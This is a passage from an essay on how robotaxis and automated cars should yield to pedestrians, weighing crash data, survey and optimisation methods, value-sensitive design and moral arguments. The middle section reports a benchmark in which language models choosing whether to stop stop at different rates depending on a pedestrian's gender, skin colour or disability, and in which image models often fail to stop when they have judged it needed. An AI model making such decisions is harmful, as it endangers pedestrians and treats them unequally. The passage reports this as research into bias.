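Pedestrian injury crashes are so rare that a change in their rate is hard to detect quickly. Waymo's previous data release, which ran to March 2026, had 6 such crashes over 220.6 million miles. The following three months added about 50 million miles and one more crash. Even if the rate had doubled that spring, there would have been about a one in four chance of seeing no more than one crash. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need nearly 900 million miles from before the change and as many from after it.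 At the spring 2026 pace, Waymo's cars in these areas would take more than four years to drive the miles needed after the change.

Close calls are more common than injuries, so a record of them would give an answer sooner. According to SFist, an Arizona bill that would have made companies report near misses to regulators failed. KQED quotes professor Billy Riggs as saying that Waymo had not been very open with its data in recent months, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research chief praises the company, on Waymo's own page, for publishing its crashes and mileage. Both can be right, because a company can be open about its crashes while keeping private how its cars behave in the millions of encounters that don't end in one.

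Courtesy would be far easier to measure. If Waymo's cars had yielded to 40 percent of waiting pedestrians before the change and 30 percent after it, an observer would need about 360 encounters from each period to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One observer in Li and colleagues' Minnesota study coded more than four times that total. Nobody has published such a count for robotaxis, and without one from before the change, a new count could show how often the cars yield now but not whether that has changed.

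## How researchers argue from experiments to design rules

Researchers can measure what people and cars do, such as how often robotaxis yield, but to derive a design rule they also need a premise about what is worth aiming for. They usually supply one by copying human drivers, asking people what they like, adding up everyone's delay, or listing the people affected and turning their values into requirements.

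### Copying human drivers

The argument for making automated cars imitate human drivers is that pedestrians already know how drivers behave, so they will find such cars predictable. According to Toyota's *How Vehicles Talk to Pedestrians*, drivers typically begin stopping earlier and farther away for a pedestrian than for a stop sign, and often inch forward when they are about to go. Toyota suggests that automated cars could do the same.

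Predictability is a good reason for a car to brake the way human drivers do, but a weak reason for it to yield as often as they do. In Minnesota, drivers yielded in 40 percent of encounters with pedestrians, so a pedestrian who always guessed that the driver wouldn't stop would be right only 60 percent of the time. A car that copied those drivers would be just as hard to predict. A car that always yielded would be easier to predict, but so would one that never did, so predictability can't be the only aim.

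Drivers' habits can also be unfair. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins found in 2015 that Black pedestrians in the United States waited about 30 percent longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield.

Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite that finding in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* and test whether general-purpose AI models have similar biases. Some researchers now use such models to make driving decisions. The benchmark, FairYield, draws on 23,812 street photographs, each with one labelled pedestrian. To test models that read text, the researchers picked photographs of people about to cross and turned them into 3,157 short descriptions. They then added a detail about the pedestrian, such as gender, religion or disability, and compared how often each model chose to stop.

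Models that read images needed a different test, because no two photographs differ only in who is crossing. The researchers first asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and needed the car to stop. If it answered yes to both, they asked separately whether the car should stop and what kind of person the pedestrian seemed to be.

| Model | Input | Pedestrians compared | How often it chose to stop |
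|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | Gender not mentioned / female | 92% / 61% |
| Mistral | Text | Female / male | 98% / 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Images | Fair white skin / dark skin | 7% / 0% |
| Qwen-3-VL | Images | Female / male | 35% / 28% |
| SPHINX | Images | Black / white | 20% / 10% |

The results show that a pedestrian's identity can change a model's decision, but they don't show that the models consistently inherit human bias. Qwen-2.5-VL matched the American pattern, while SPHINX stopped twice as often for people it classified as Black as for those it classified as white. GPT-4o, the largest model, nearly always stopped, and its stopping rate differed by about half a percentage point between religions. The researchers left it out of the image test because it refused to guess people's identity from photographs.

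The text results are more reliable than the image results, because dim lighting in a photograph could lead a model both to label the pedestrian's skin as darker and to choose not to stop. Some text descriptions may still have been confusing. Qwen-3 stopped for only 10 percent of pedestrians described as paralysed, perhaps because the word implied that they couldn't step into the road. None of the models was controlling a car, and all but GPT-4o were small.

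The image models also had a more basic problem than bias, one that would make a car driven by any of them dangerous to everyone. Even after indicating that a pedestrian needed the car to stop, they typically selected stopping in only 1 to 30 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Engineers could reply that they can copy drivers selectively, by keeping the early braking and removing personal details from the model's input. Yoldas and colleagues found that models tended to stop more often without these details. Removing them takes care, since the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned gender 258 times without being prompted to. Removing them could also do harm, because a car can allow more time for pedestrians it identifies as blind or using a wheelchair.

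If automated cars copy only the good habits of human drivers, someone still has to decide which habits are good. Sun and colleagues warn that an accurate model of human drivers may not give a car the right goals.

### Asking people what they like

Another approach is to ask people which behaviour they prefer. *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023), a University of British Columbia project, surveyed 1,133 residents of the province. Each watched eight short clips of a car meeting a pedestrian at a Vancouver crosswalk with no signal. People drove all eight cars, but the researchers told participants that four of them, chosen at random, were self-driving. Participants rated how well the car yielded, how comfortable the pedestrian felt and how low the risk of injury was.

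Since the driving was the same under both labels, the experiment isolates people's feelings about automation. Gill and colleagues expressed these feelings as the extra seconds of post-encroachment time a supposedly self-driving car would have to leave to seem as comfortable as a human-driven one. On average, people were slightly biased against self-driving cars. Forty-one percent had a bias of at least a second against them, and 34 percent had a bias of at least a second in their favour. The researchers recommend that automated cars leave 3.7 seconds more than human drivers do, which would be enough for 85 percent of people.

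The recommendation depends heavily on the 85 percent figure, which is a convention in traffic engineering. The median person needed less than one extra second, so a designer who wanted to satisfy half the population would derive a very different rule from the same answers.

The 3.7 seconds is also probably too high. The researchers estimated each person's bias from only four ratings under each label, and random error makes such estimates vary more than the biases themselves. For comfort, 13.5 percent of the individual estimates differed significantly from zero, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Even if nobody had any bias, random error with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds would make 15 percent of people seem to need at least 3.7 extra seconds. The recommendation also goes beyond what participants saw, because every clip had a post-encroachment time of 4 seconds or less.

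It also matters whose preferences these were. The researchers recruited people in late 2021, largely through Facebook and Instagram, and weighted the answers to match the province's population by race, education and rural residence. Participants judged a stranger's comfort from a video, and few had probably encountered an automated car. No one answered as a passenger losing time or as a driver stuck behind the car.

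They also judged one encounter at a time. If a robotaxi meets 20 pedestrians on a trip and loses 3.7 seconds to each, the trip takes 74 seconds longer. Someone could accept the delay in every clip and still object to the total. Colley (2024), who works on simulations of city traffic, writes that the effects of regular stops for pedestrians can spread through traffic and slow it down overall. Researchers surveying people about a whole city would have to describe those delays and ask people to weigh them against easier crossings.

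Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a car should make up for people's feelings about it. Because the driving was identical, the extra 3.7 seconds would not compensate for anything the car did worse. By the same reasoning, human drivers should give extra time to people who felt more comfortable with automation. About 90 percent of participants also wanted a person in the driver's seat. A designer who adds the extra seconds because preferences are decisive would have to follow that preference too, which would rule out robotaxis as they now operate.

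Gill and colleagues reply, with good reason, that comfort matters for its own sake. People who find a street unpleasant may walk less, and the region wants them to walk more. They propose the extra time for an initial testing period and would relax it as the public grew more comfortable. This is reasonable as a temporary courtesy, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would prevent collisions.

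### Robots in corridors and doorways

Researchers can also watch what people do around a machine instead of asking them. Small robots suit this because an assertive one can do little damage. In the dense-crowd experiment described earlier, a robot designed on the assumption that people would make room got through about as well as one steered by a person. This does not necessarily mean that people accept assertive machines.

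The experiment shows that people cooperate with a robot, but they may do so without accepting it. In a doorway too narrow for two, a person may step back from a robot because they are polite, curious or afraid of being bumped. A researcher who records only who went first can't tell these motives apart. To find out whether people minded, the researcher would have to ask them, or see whether they later chose another door.

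The evidence on cars suggests that the difference matters. In the Michigan virtual-reality experiment, people trusted a car less when they thought it was driving aggressively. Soni and Fox's volunteers gave way to a slow automated vehicle in 43 percent of conflicts, but unlike a pedestrian on her way to work, they had agreed to take part in a contest with it.

### Adding up everyone's delay

Optimisation is meant to take everyone's interests into account at once by having the planner minimise a weighted total of their delays. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a method of this kind for overtaking. The method scores each possible path by how well it fits the reasons of the people involved, with an adjustable weight for each person, and includes a term that discourages leaving anyone out.

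A small example with invented delays shows how much depends on the weights. A car carrying one passenger, with two other drivers behind it, approaches a woman waiting to cross. It can slow to a safe speed and go first, which delays the passenger and both drivers by 2 seconds each and makes the woman wait 6 seconds. Or it can stop for her, which delays the other three by 8 seconds each. Assume that both options are equally cautious, so that only courtesy is at stake. If a second of delay has weight a for the passenger, b for each following driver and c for the pedestrian, the totals are

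going first = 2a + 4b + 6c

stopping = 8a + 16b

and the car should stop when c is greater than a + 2b.

| Passenger's weight | Each following driver's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Total if the car goes first | Total if it stops | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 24 | Go first |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 24 | Go first |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 8 | Stop |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 30 | 24 | Stop |

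The delays are the same in every row. When the pedestrian's time counts double, the car goes first if the designer includes the delay to the drivers behind it, and stops if the designer leaves that delay out. Even an experiment that measured every delay precisely would not show which row to use.

Equal weights favour whichever side has more people. With all weights at 1, the car would go first if the woman were alone and stop if four people were waiting. Someone trying to cross a busy road alone would nearly always have to wait, however many cars had already passed her. A designer could prevent this by making each further second of her wait count for more than the last, but that choice is also a judgement.

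Better software makes the choice of weights more important, because a planner that is better at optimizing the goals its designers specified will also do so at the expense of whatever they left out. Sun and colleagues observe that older planners, which kept out of people's way, tended to be too conservative, whereas newer ones that predict people's reactions have begun to cut in and edge forward.

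People who favour optimisation can answer that every rule implies some weights, so it is better to write them down. With n drivers behind, the car in the example should stop only if c is greater than a + nb. Stopping even with ten drivers behind implies that a second of the woman's time is worth more than eleven seconds of anyone else's. There may be a good reason for this, for instance that she has priority and the others don't. But that reason is a principle about entitlement, and the calculation can only show how much delay results from following it.

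### Turning values into requirements

Value-sensitive design, a method that dates from the 1990s, starts with the people affected. *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, distinguishes direct from indirect stakeholders. At a crossing, the pedestrian and passenger are direct stakeholders, and a shopkeeper on the street might be an indirect one. Designers list these people, ask what each values, look for conflicts and turn the results into requirements that engineers can test.

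The main example for pedestrians comes from Stanford University. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a crosswalk partly hidden from the approaching car. The researchers started from values such as safety, legality and mobility. Their planner estimates the probability that someone is crossing and uses it to adjust the car's acceleration. They tested the planner in a real car on a closed course.

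Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, describe a version of Thornton's planner for a crosswalk without a signal. The planner adds up four scores. The legality and safety scores reward stopping when a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, the efficiency score rewards speed when nobody is there, and the smoothness score discourages abrupt changes in acceleration. The scores account for mobility only through the car's speed and don't count how long a pedestrian has been waiting, even though pedestrians value mobility as much as passengers do.

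Choosing the sizes of such scores also takes judgement. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) describes a similar planner, in which the car earns 100 points for finishing its route, loses 50 for not yielding and loses 5 for driving faster than 6 metres a second when it can't see a pedestrian crossing. In one simulation, a parked vehicle hid a pedestrian, and the car slowed so much that it ended up too close behind the vehicle to steer around it. Thornton judged the planner too conservative. A simpler rule, which slowed the car according to how much of the road its sensors couldn't see, let the car speed up again and narrowly avoid the pedestrian.

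A list of values can show that a car should be penalized more for not yielding than for driving too fast, but not how much more. In a dissertation from the same year, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton used virtue ethics to help set the balance between following a path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic laws. An engineer could use a virtue such as prudence to judge which of these matters most, but would still have to choose the numbers.

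Kapania and colleagues started from Thornton's requirements and reached a different design. Their efficiency requirement is that the car yield only once a pedestrian starts to cross. This is really a decision about courtesy, because the car will not stop for someone waiting at the kerb. Their car also speeds up if a pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop before the crosswalk.

Kapania and colleagues compared the two planners in 1,500 simulated crossings, and both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. Thornton's planner slowed down even for pedestrians who were going to let the car pass. Kapania and colleagues consider it more efficient to avoid this, but that is true only if the software can tell who is going to wait. The simulated pedestrians never changed their minds, and the speed limit was only 16 km/h. Thornton's planner can also account for whether a pedestrian is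 distracted, walking or standing still, but the researchers fixed this setting at standing still for the comparison.

*A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the method with 16 people from companies connected with automated vehicles. In the exercise, a car is 100 feet from a crosswalk on a 25 mph street, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20 percent chance of stepping out. Groups aimed to list at least 20 stakeholders, then picked three to five and looked for conflicts between those stakeholders' values. They could resolve a conflict by satisfying both sides (with a footbridge, for instance), partly satisfying each, or choosing one over the other.

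Participants found the exercise useful and said it made them think of people they would have overlooked. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers had no comparison group and didn't test whether the resulting designs were better. One participant complained that "there was no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders". The researchers had deliberately left that choice open, but it can decide the outcome. A group that leaves out the drivers behind the automated car gives them zero weight, as in the third row of the table above.

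Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) include both prioritising values and handling tensions between them among eight grand challenges for value-sensitive design. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) argues that today's systems typically optimise for safety and efficiency without dealing openly with such conflicts. The best defence of value-sensitive design is that it makes judgements easier to find and revise. For example, if Thornton's scores had included an entry for the pedestrian's wait, an engineer who set it to zero would have had to explain why.

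## Moral arguments about how much a car owes pedestrians

An engineer who decides how much a pedestrian's wait should count needs a reason that other people could accept. Some of the reasons people give imply that automated cars should yield more readily than human drivers do, and others imply that they should yield no more than a good human driver does. Several of these reasons are much stronger arguments for caution than for courtesy.

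### Whoever brings the danger

The most familiar argument for yielding more rests on the duty of care:

- Anyone who brings a serious danger into a shared place owes the people there more care than they owe in return.
- At a crossing, nearly all the danger comes from the car.
- Therefore an automated car should give way to pedestrians more readily than human drivers now do.

The premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A car that slows until it could stop in time has taken care, even if it then goes before the pedestrian. The premises also apply to human drivers, who pose the same danger. If the argument works, it shows that human drivers yield too little and that automated cars should yield only as much as every driver should.

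We can argue from care to courtesy by asking why the woman at the kerb has to wait at all. If another pedestrian were coming towards her, the two would adjust their steps and hardly lose a second. She stands still for four seconds because the car could kill her, so most of her wait is a precaution against a danger the car creates. It seems fair that whoever creates a danger should bear the burden of the precautions against it. But even people who pose no danger to each other have to take turns at a narrow doorway, so this argument doesn't cover her whole wait. It also doesn't settle what the car should do when sparing her four seconds would burden the people in and behind it far more.

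*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes arguments by the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm that someone whose recklessness causes a dangerous situation may fairly bear more of the risk in it. Their arguments concern crashes, but the same reasoning suggests that a car owes less to a pedestrian who runs out without looking than to one who waited for a gap. Still, a broken leg is hardly a fair consequence of a moment's carelessness. The distinction is also much less useful to a car's planner, which has about a second to tell a reckless adult from a confused one, than to a court judging the case afterwards.

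A related argument is that passengers choose their ride and benefit from it, while pedestrians never agreed to the risk and suffer nearly all the injuries when a car hits them. If people who endanger others for their own benefit must keep the danger as low as they reasonably can, passengers should accept delays that make pedestrians safer. The German ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view of crashes. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center quotes its rule that the people who generate "mobility risks" must not sacrifice those who aren't involved.

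Whether a robotaxi adds to pedestrians' risk depends on what it is compared with, as inconvenience did in Sun and colleagues' definition of courtesy. A robotaxi adds risk compared with an empty street, but Waymo's estimates imply that it has about 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than the average human driver over the same distance. At those rates, robotaxis could travel about 13 times as far as the cars they replaced before injuring as many pedestrians.

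Causing less harm than human drivers is a strong reason to welcome robotaxis, but it doesn't remove the duty to reduce the remaining harm where that is easy. A factory that cuts its pollution by nine tenths still has a duty to its neighbours to remove the last tenth if doing so is cheap. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) quote a German principle that automated systems deserve a licence only if they promise at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This is a minimum, and pedestrians can reasonably ask for more. Slowing from 50 to 28 km/h for someone at the kerb delays the car by only about 2 seconds. Stopping for everyone near the road causes far more delay and may make nobody safer, so the argument from consent supports unconditional yielding much less strongly than it supports slowing.

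### A driver that never gets tired

People forgive human drivers many mistakes because drivers get tired, look away and have to decide in an instant. Rebecca Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, notes that the law allows some leniency to a person who had no time to think. Software doesn't get tired or look at a phone, and engineers have months to decide how a car should treat someone at the kerb. If these limits are the reason to expect little of human drivers, people should expect more of automated cars.

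The problem with this argument is that an excuse reduces blame without changing the duty. A tired driver who fails to stop at a zebra crossing has still done something wrong. The argument therefore supports holding automated cars to the standard of an alert driver who obeys the law. At American crosswalks, that would mean yielding far more often than the 40 percent in the Minnesota counts, but the argument gives no reason to stop where an alert, lawful driver would go first.

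Automated cars also have weaknesses that human drivers don't. Their software may fail to understand a wave, or misjudge whether a person in a wheelchair means to cross. Engineers know about such weaknesses before the car goes on the road, so they can't claim to be surprised by the mistakes that result. Where the software understands less than a good driver would, the car should go slower than a good driver would. By the same reasoning, the car may need less margin where it reacts faster.

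### One rule for a whole fleet

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford and was surprised that they spent their meetings discussing how a car should approach a crosswalk. He describes this in *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, an article in The Conversation written soon after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. He argues that the question is hard partly because an engineer's answer becomes policy for every car that runs the software.

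This suggests an argument for greater caution:

- A human driver's choice affects one encounter, but a software rule governs every encounter that a fleet has.
- Over enough encounters, a tiny risk becomes a predictable number of injuries.
- People who can foresee injuries and prevent them at a reasonable cost should do so.
- Therefore a company should choose a more cautious rule than an individual driver might follow.

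Some invented numbers help to test it. Suppose that driving past a person at the kerb has a 1 in 50 million chance of injuring them, and that stopping removes this risk but takes 8 seconds. A human driver meets 10 such people a day, and each car in a fleet of 100,000 meets 100.

| | One driver over 50 years | The fleet over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 182,500 | 3.65 billion |
| Expected injuries if the car never stops | 0.004 | 73 |
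| Time lost if it always stops | 17 days | 925 years |
| Time lost per injury prevented | 12.7 years | 12.7 years |

The size of a company's fleet doesn't by itself show that its cars should yield more than a human driver would. A single driver will probably never hurt anyone by not stopping and can hardly be expected to think about it, while the company can be nearly certain that its cars will hurt dozens of people a year. But the delays from stopping grow along with the injuries, so preventing one injury takes the same amount of delay in both cases. If that is too much delay to justify stopping for the driver, it is also too much for the fleet.

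Size does change the company's position. It can't rely on luck to avoid injuries, it can measure what its rule does, and it can correct every car at once. A mistake about wheelchair users would also recur at every crossing, so the same people would keep facing the danger. These are good reasons to make a company justify its rule in public and to look for precautions that cause less delay. If slowing down added 2 seconds and removed the same risk, preventing each injury would require 3.2 years of delay instead of 12.7.

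People may also disagree about how much a total loss of 12.7 years matters when it is made up of eight-second delays. Some philosophers deny that any number of trivial losses can outweigh a serious injury to one person. Taken strictly, this view would rule out nearly all driving, because, as Himmelreich points out, any car moving faster than walking pace could hit a child who runs out at the last moment. So anyone who accepts cars on the street already accepts some loss of safety to save time.

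In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), Himmelreich concludes that how to balance safety against speed is a political matter. His example is a fleet that could avoid left turns by driving around the block, which is safer but slower. He thinks moral philosophy and surveys of public opinion are not enough to settle the right balance, because people reasonably disagree and also pursue their own interests, so a workable rule has to be one they have reason to go along with. He also asks whether a passenger who is late should be able to pay for a ride that yields less to pedestrians. Selling such exemptions seems harmless if yielding is only a favour from the passenger, but if pedestrians have a claim to it, the company would be selling something that belongs to them.

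A political process would settle who decides, but the people deciding would still need reasons. The process could also treat pedestrians badly, because children walk a great deal and can't vote, and in many places most voters drive. The duty of care and the argument from consent remain useful as limits on what a majority may choose.

### What trolley cases leave out

Much of the writing on the ethics of automated cars concerns emergencies rather than ordinary crossings. It draws on the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. In its best-known form, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes the version for cars, in which the software must choose between two almost certainly fatal crashes.

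Nassim JafariNaimi rejects this framing in *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2017). She argues that enthusiasm for safer cars makes programmed decisions about who dies look like a necessary trade-off, and that "utilitarian framings" hide what is at stake. As Nyholm summarises her reasons, real situations are deeply uncertain, a person's place within them matters, and their consequences spread well beyond the immediate outcome. A principle that resolves a simplified dilemma may therefore fail in real traffic.

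A trolley case set at a zebra crossing begins when the car can no longer stop, but the choice that mattered came several seconds earlier, when the car could have slowed to 28 km/h. Nyholm recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to a similar puzzle, about whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one. She refused to answer and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

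JafariNaimi proposes rethinking transport and the design of cities, starting from care for the people whom cars kill and for the groups that existing biases leave more exposed. On this view, an argument about whether the passenger or the pedestrian should lose 8 seconds takes too much for granted, because a city could slow all the traffic on the street or send it elsewhere. This is a good reason for a city to look beyond the car's software, but engineers still have to program cars for today's streets, where either the passenger or the pedestrian has to wait.

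*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the use of trolley cases. According to Nyholm, Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which doesn't describe every real gas but is still useful in theory. Nyholm adds that Foot and Thomson used trolley cases to illustrate moral distinctions that don't depend on counting lives, so the cases need not lead to utilitarianism. These are fair replies, but trolley cases still don't help much with yielding, because every outcome in them is certain, and so they can't show how fast a car should pass a pedestrian who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stepping out.

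### Fairness to passengers and the traffic behind

The case for yielding no more than a good human driver often starts with fairness. Everyone's time matters, whether they are walking or riding, and priority rules give each of them a turn. A car that always gives up its turn makes its passengers and the people behind it wait more than their share.

This argument is stronger for the people behind the car than for its passengers. Passengers could choose a service that yields a lot, and some might be glad to. The drivers behind have no say, but a company whose cars stop for everyone gives up their time as well as its customers'.

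Pedestrians can answer that waiting is harder on them than on passengers, because they wait in the rain, beside moving traffic, while passengers sit in comfort. They can also point out that human drivers have for decades driven through crosswalks where someone was waiting. Extra courtesy from automated cars might not make up for this fairly, since the passengers it delayed would not necessarily be the drivers who failed to stop. Fairness is a better reason to respect priority in both directions. The car would give way every time the pedestrian had priority, which few human drivers do, and could go first when she did not.

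### Whose habits should change

Another reason to copy good human drivers is that people on the street already know what to expect of them. Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids question this reasoning, though they agree that mixed traffic causes problems because automated cars follow rules strictly while human drivers bend them. Making automated cars drive more like people is only one remedy. Designers could also keep a person involved in the driving, which is not possible in a fully automated car, or governments could make human driving more like automated driving, with speed limiters and with alcohol locks that stop people from driving drunk. Nyholm and Smids propose that whichever side has the morally and legally better habit should set the standard.

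They expect people to object that speed limiters take away drivers' freedom, or offend their dignity by denying them the chance to obey the law by choice. They reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, and that drivers would still have plenty of other rules to obey by choice. They also argue that once a much safer way of driving exists, people who keep driving themselves acquire a duty to take extra precautions.

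Under this principle, if the law requires drivers to stop at crosswalks and most don't, automated cars should stop and human drivers should learn from them. If human drivers also stopped, a pedestrian who has started to cross would be in less danger from cars in the next lane. But the principle doesn't support stopping where the car has priority, because a human driver who goes first there has no bad habit to correct.

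In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Himmelreich rejects proposals to make pedestrians and cyclists adapt to the cars by ending jaywalking or having cyclists carry transponders. He compares these proposals to a clothing chain telling customers to lose weight because it can't make their size. The comparison is a little unfair, since pedestrians already have to look before stepping out, and few people think that unreasonable. But a transponder, unlike a speed limiter, places the burden on the person endangered rather than the person creating the danger.

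Experts may be more willing than Nyholm and Smids to let cars bend rules. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. The passenger was in a hurry and the oncoming lane was empty, but solid double lines prohibited overtaking. The specialists consistently put safety first, but accepted some flexibility about the rules when strict obedience would undermine other important values. The 12 academics and 6 people from industry were recruited through the researchers' own networks and referrals, so their views are not a guide to what cyclists or pedestrians would accept. Flexibility could also help pedestrians, for example if a car stopped for someone who had been waiting for several minutes, even though the car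 had priority.

### Riders who go back to human drivers

The most surprising argument against yielding too much is that it could cost lives:

- Automated cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.
- If automated cars stop too often, some riders will go back to cars with human drivers.
- Therefore very courteous cars could lead to more injuries than they prevent.

*What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) uses similar reasoning to argue for introducing automated cars as soon as possible. It supposes that they could cut road deaths by 90 percent, and compares waiting to leaving a trolley on its current track, which represents human drivers killing a million people a year.

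Waymo's figures suggest that few riders would have to leave. Its cars were in about 0.026 crashes that injured a pedestrian per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.343 for human drivers. Suppose that extra yielding halved the robotaxis' rate but sent a share s of their miles back to average human drivers. Pedestrian injuries would rise overall if

0.013 × (1 − s) + 0.343 × s > 0.026

which happens once s is above about 4 percent. Even if the extra yielding prevented every pedestrian injury that robotaxis cause, losing 7.6 percent of the miles would cancel the gain. If the yielding were pure courtesy and prevented no injuries, losing any riders to human drivers would make pedestrians less safe.

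The numbers therefore support the argument, provided that riders do leave. Nobody appears to have published evidence on how many riders a given delay drives away or what they do instead. If half of those who left took a bus, walked or stayed at home, and hurt nobody by doing so, the 4 percent threshold would rise to about 8 percent. Testing the argument would also require evidence on how safe the replacement drivers are, since a sober taxi driver may be much safer than the average motorist, and on how much the extra yielding changes the robotaxis' own injury rate.

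A robotaxi company could collect much of this evidence itself. It could randomly assign regular customers to one of two settings that are equally cautious but differ in how often the car lets pedestrians go first. It could then compare how often each group booked again and ask customers who left how they now travel. Five extra stops of 8 seconds each would make a 15-minute ride 4.4 percent longer. The company would reach the 4 percent threshold only if it lost nearly 1 percent of its riders' miles for every 1 percent added to the journey time. A loss that large is possible, but riders may barely notice an extra 40 seconds.

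Even good evidence would leave a moral difficulty. It seems wrong to make pedestrians wait longer to keep riders from switching to human-driven cars, when those riders would be putting pedestrians in greater danger to save less than a minute. A city could instead make human driving safer, for instance with the speed limiters that Nyholm and Smids favour. Until it did, however, the extra injuries would still occur, and a company that ignored them would be putting its own safety record ahead of pedestrians' safety.

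### Whether a car may threaten pedestrians

A car that always brakes cannot deter people who step out on purpose. In the game models described earlier, a credible threat could solve this problem. The car could threaten to hit people, or make them uncomfortable by coming close. It could also take its turn when it has priority, which may look much the same to a pedestrian but is morally very different.

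A threat to hit someone is either a bluff or real. Hansen, the editor of a trade magazine, mentions a developer's suggestion that cars could scare pedestrians off by lurching "safely" towards them, and predicts that people would soon learn that the threat was idle. If the threat is real, the software must sometimes carry it out. Camara and Fox write in their 2022 review, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, that a court might regard a pedestrian's death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated, which would generally make it murder and not manslaughter. They add that there is almost no precedent for engineers designing a system to harm members of the public on purpose, even to help a larger number of people.

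Human drivers also frighten pedestrians into waiting, and they kill some of them. But when a distracted driver hits someone, the collision serves no purpose. If a car were programmed to frighten pedestrians into waiting, occasional collisions would make the threat believable, so the car would be using some people's injuries to make others wait. Many philosophers who write about trolley problems distinguish between harming someone as a means, as this car would, and harming someone as a side effect. Even if it is permissible to kill one person to save five, the harm here would save passengers only a few seconds.

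Causing discomfort is far less serious because nobody gets hurt, but Camara and Fox say that its legal status is unclear too. They report that the UK Law Commission considered their model in its work on automated vehicles, and that a key question was whether a machine may lawfully inflict "negative utilities", meaning anything unpleasant, on people in public places. The closest case they can find is an experiment in which Facebook showed some users negative news to make them sad, without their consent. After it became public in 2014, many people condemned it as unethical, though it may not have been illegal. They also mention reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has shown jaywalkers on public screens and tried using face recognition to send them fines, and that Hubei province has sprayed jaywalkers with water. A car could break data protection law if it recognised individual pedestrians,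 and equality law if it guessed their behaviour from age or gender.

The moral problem with making pedestrians uncomfortable is that it affects the wrong people most. A man who steps in front of a car for fun will barely notice it coming within a metre of him, while an anxious or partially sighted person may stop using the street. A car programmed to intimidate pedestrians would also give its passengers the same advantage that human drivers get by buying heavy vehicles to make others give way. Camara and Fox treat that as a problem in their own review, and suggest that a tax could discourage it.

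A car that takes its lawful turn to go approaches at a speed from which it can stop, goes ahead because it has priority, and brakes if a pedestrian steps out anyway. Because it brakes, it isn't threatening the pedestrian, who waits because it is the car's turn and would have nothing to fear if she knew exactly how the software worked. However, someone determined to walk out still can. A fine might deter that person. A fine is also a threat, but lawmakers set it and the pedestrian can challenge it in court. A company that punished pedestrians through its cars would be judging a dispute about its own customers' time.

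### Jaywalking and the claim to the street

Calling a pedestrian's behaviour "exploitation" implies that she is taking something that doesn't belong to her. That implication is plainly false at a crosswalk where she has priority. In the middle of a block, its truth depends on whether cars should have the road to themselves between crossings, an arrangement only about a century old.

According to the historian Peter Norton, Americans in the early twentieth century commonly saw city streets as places for everyone, including children at play, and blamed motorists when cars killed pedestrians. In the 1920s, motoring clubs, car dealers and manufacturers campaigned to change this. They popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country person who didn't know how to behave in a city. They also promoted rules confining pedestrians to crossings, and Los Angeles's 1925 ordinance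 became a model for other cities.

If that account is right, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a car that can easily stop is taking back some of the access to the road that people on foot used to have. One of the main reasons for keeping pedestrians off the road was that cars killed them. Automated cars weaken that reason, and Himmelreich asks whether cities would still need crosswalks if people could cross safely anywhere. But the origin of a rule doesn't settle whether it is a good rule now, and people who had no part in the campaigns of the 1920s have come to depend on traffic that keeps moving.

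Bus riders are the clearest example. If a bus with 40 passengers loses 8 seconds so that one pedestrian can save 4, the passengers lose 320 seconds in total. Many of them are poorer than the people in robotaxis, and nearly all of them are pedestrians at both ends of the trip. It was fair to call it "exploitation" when people blocked the automated minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala for fun.

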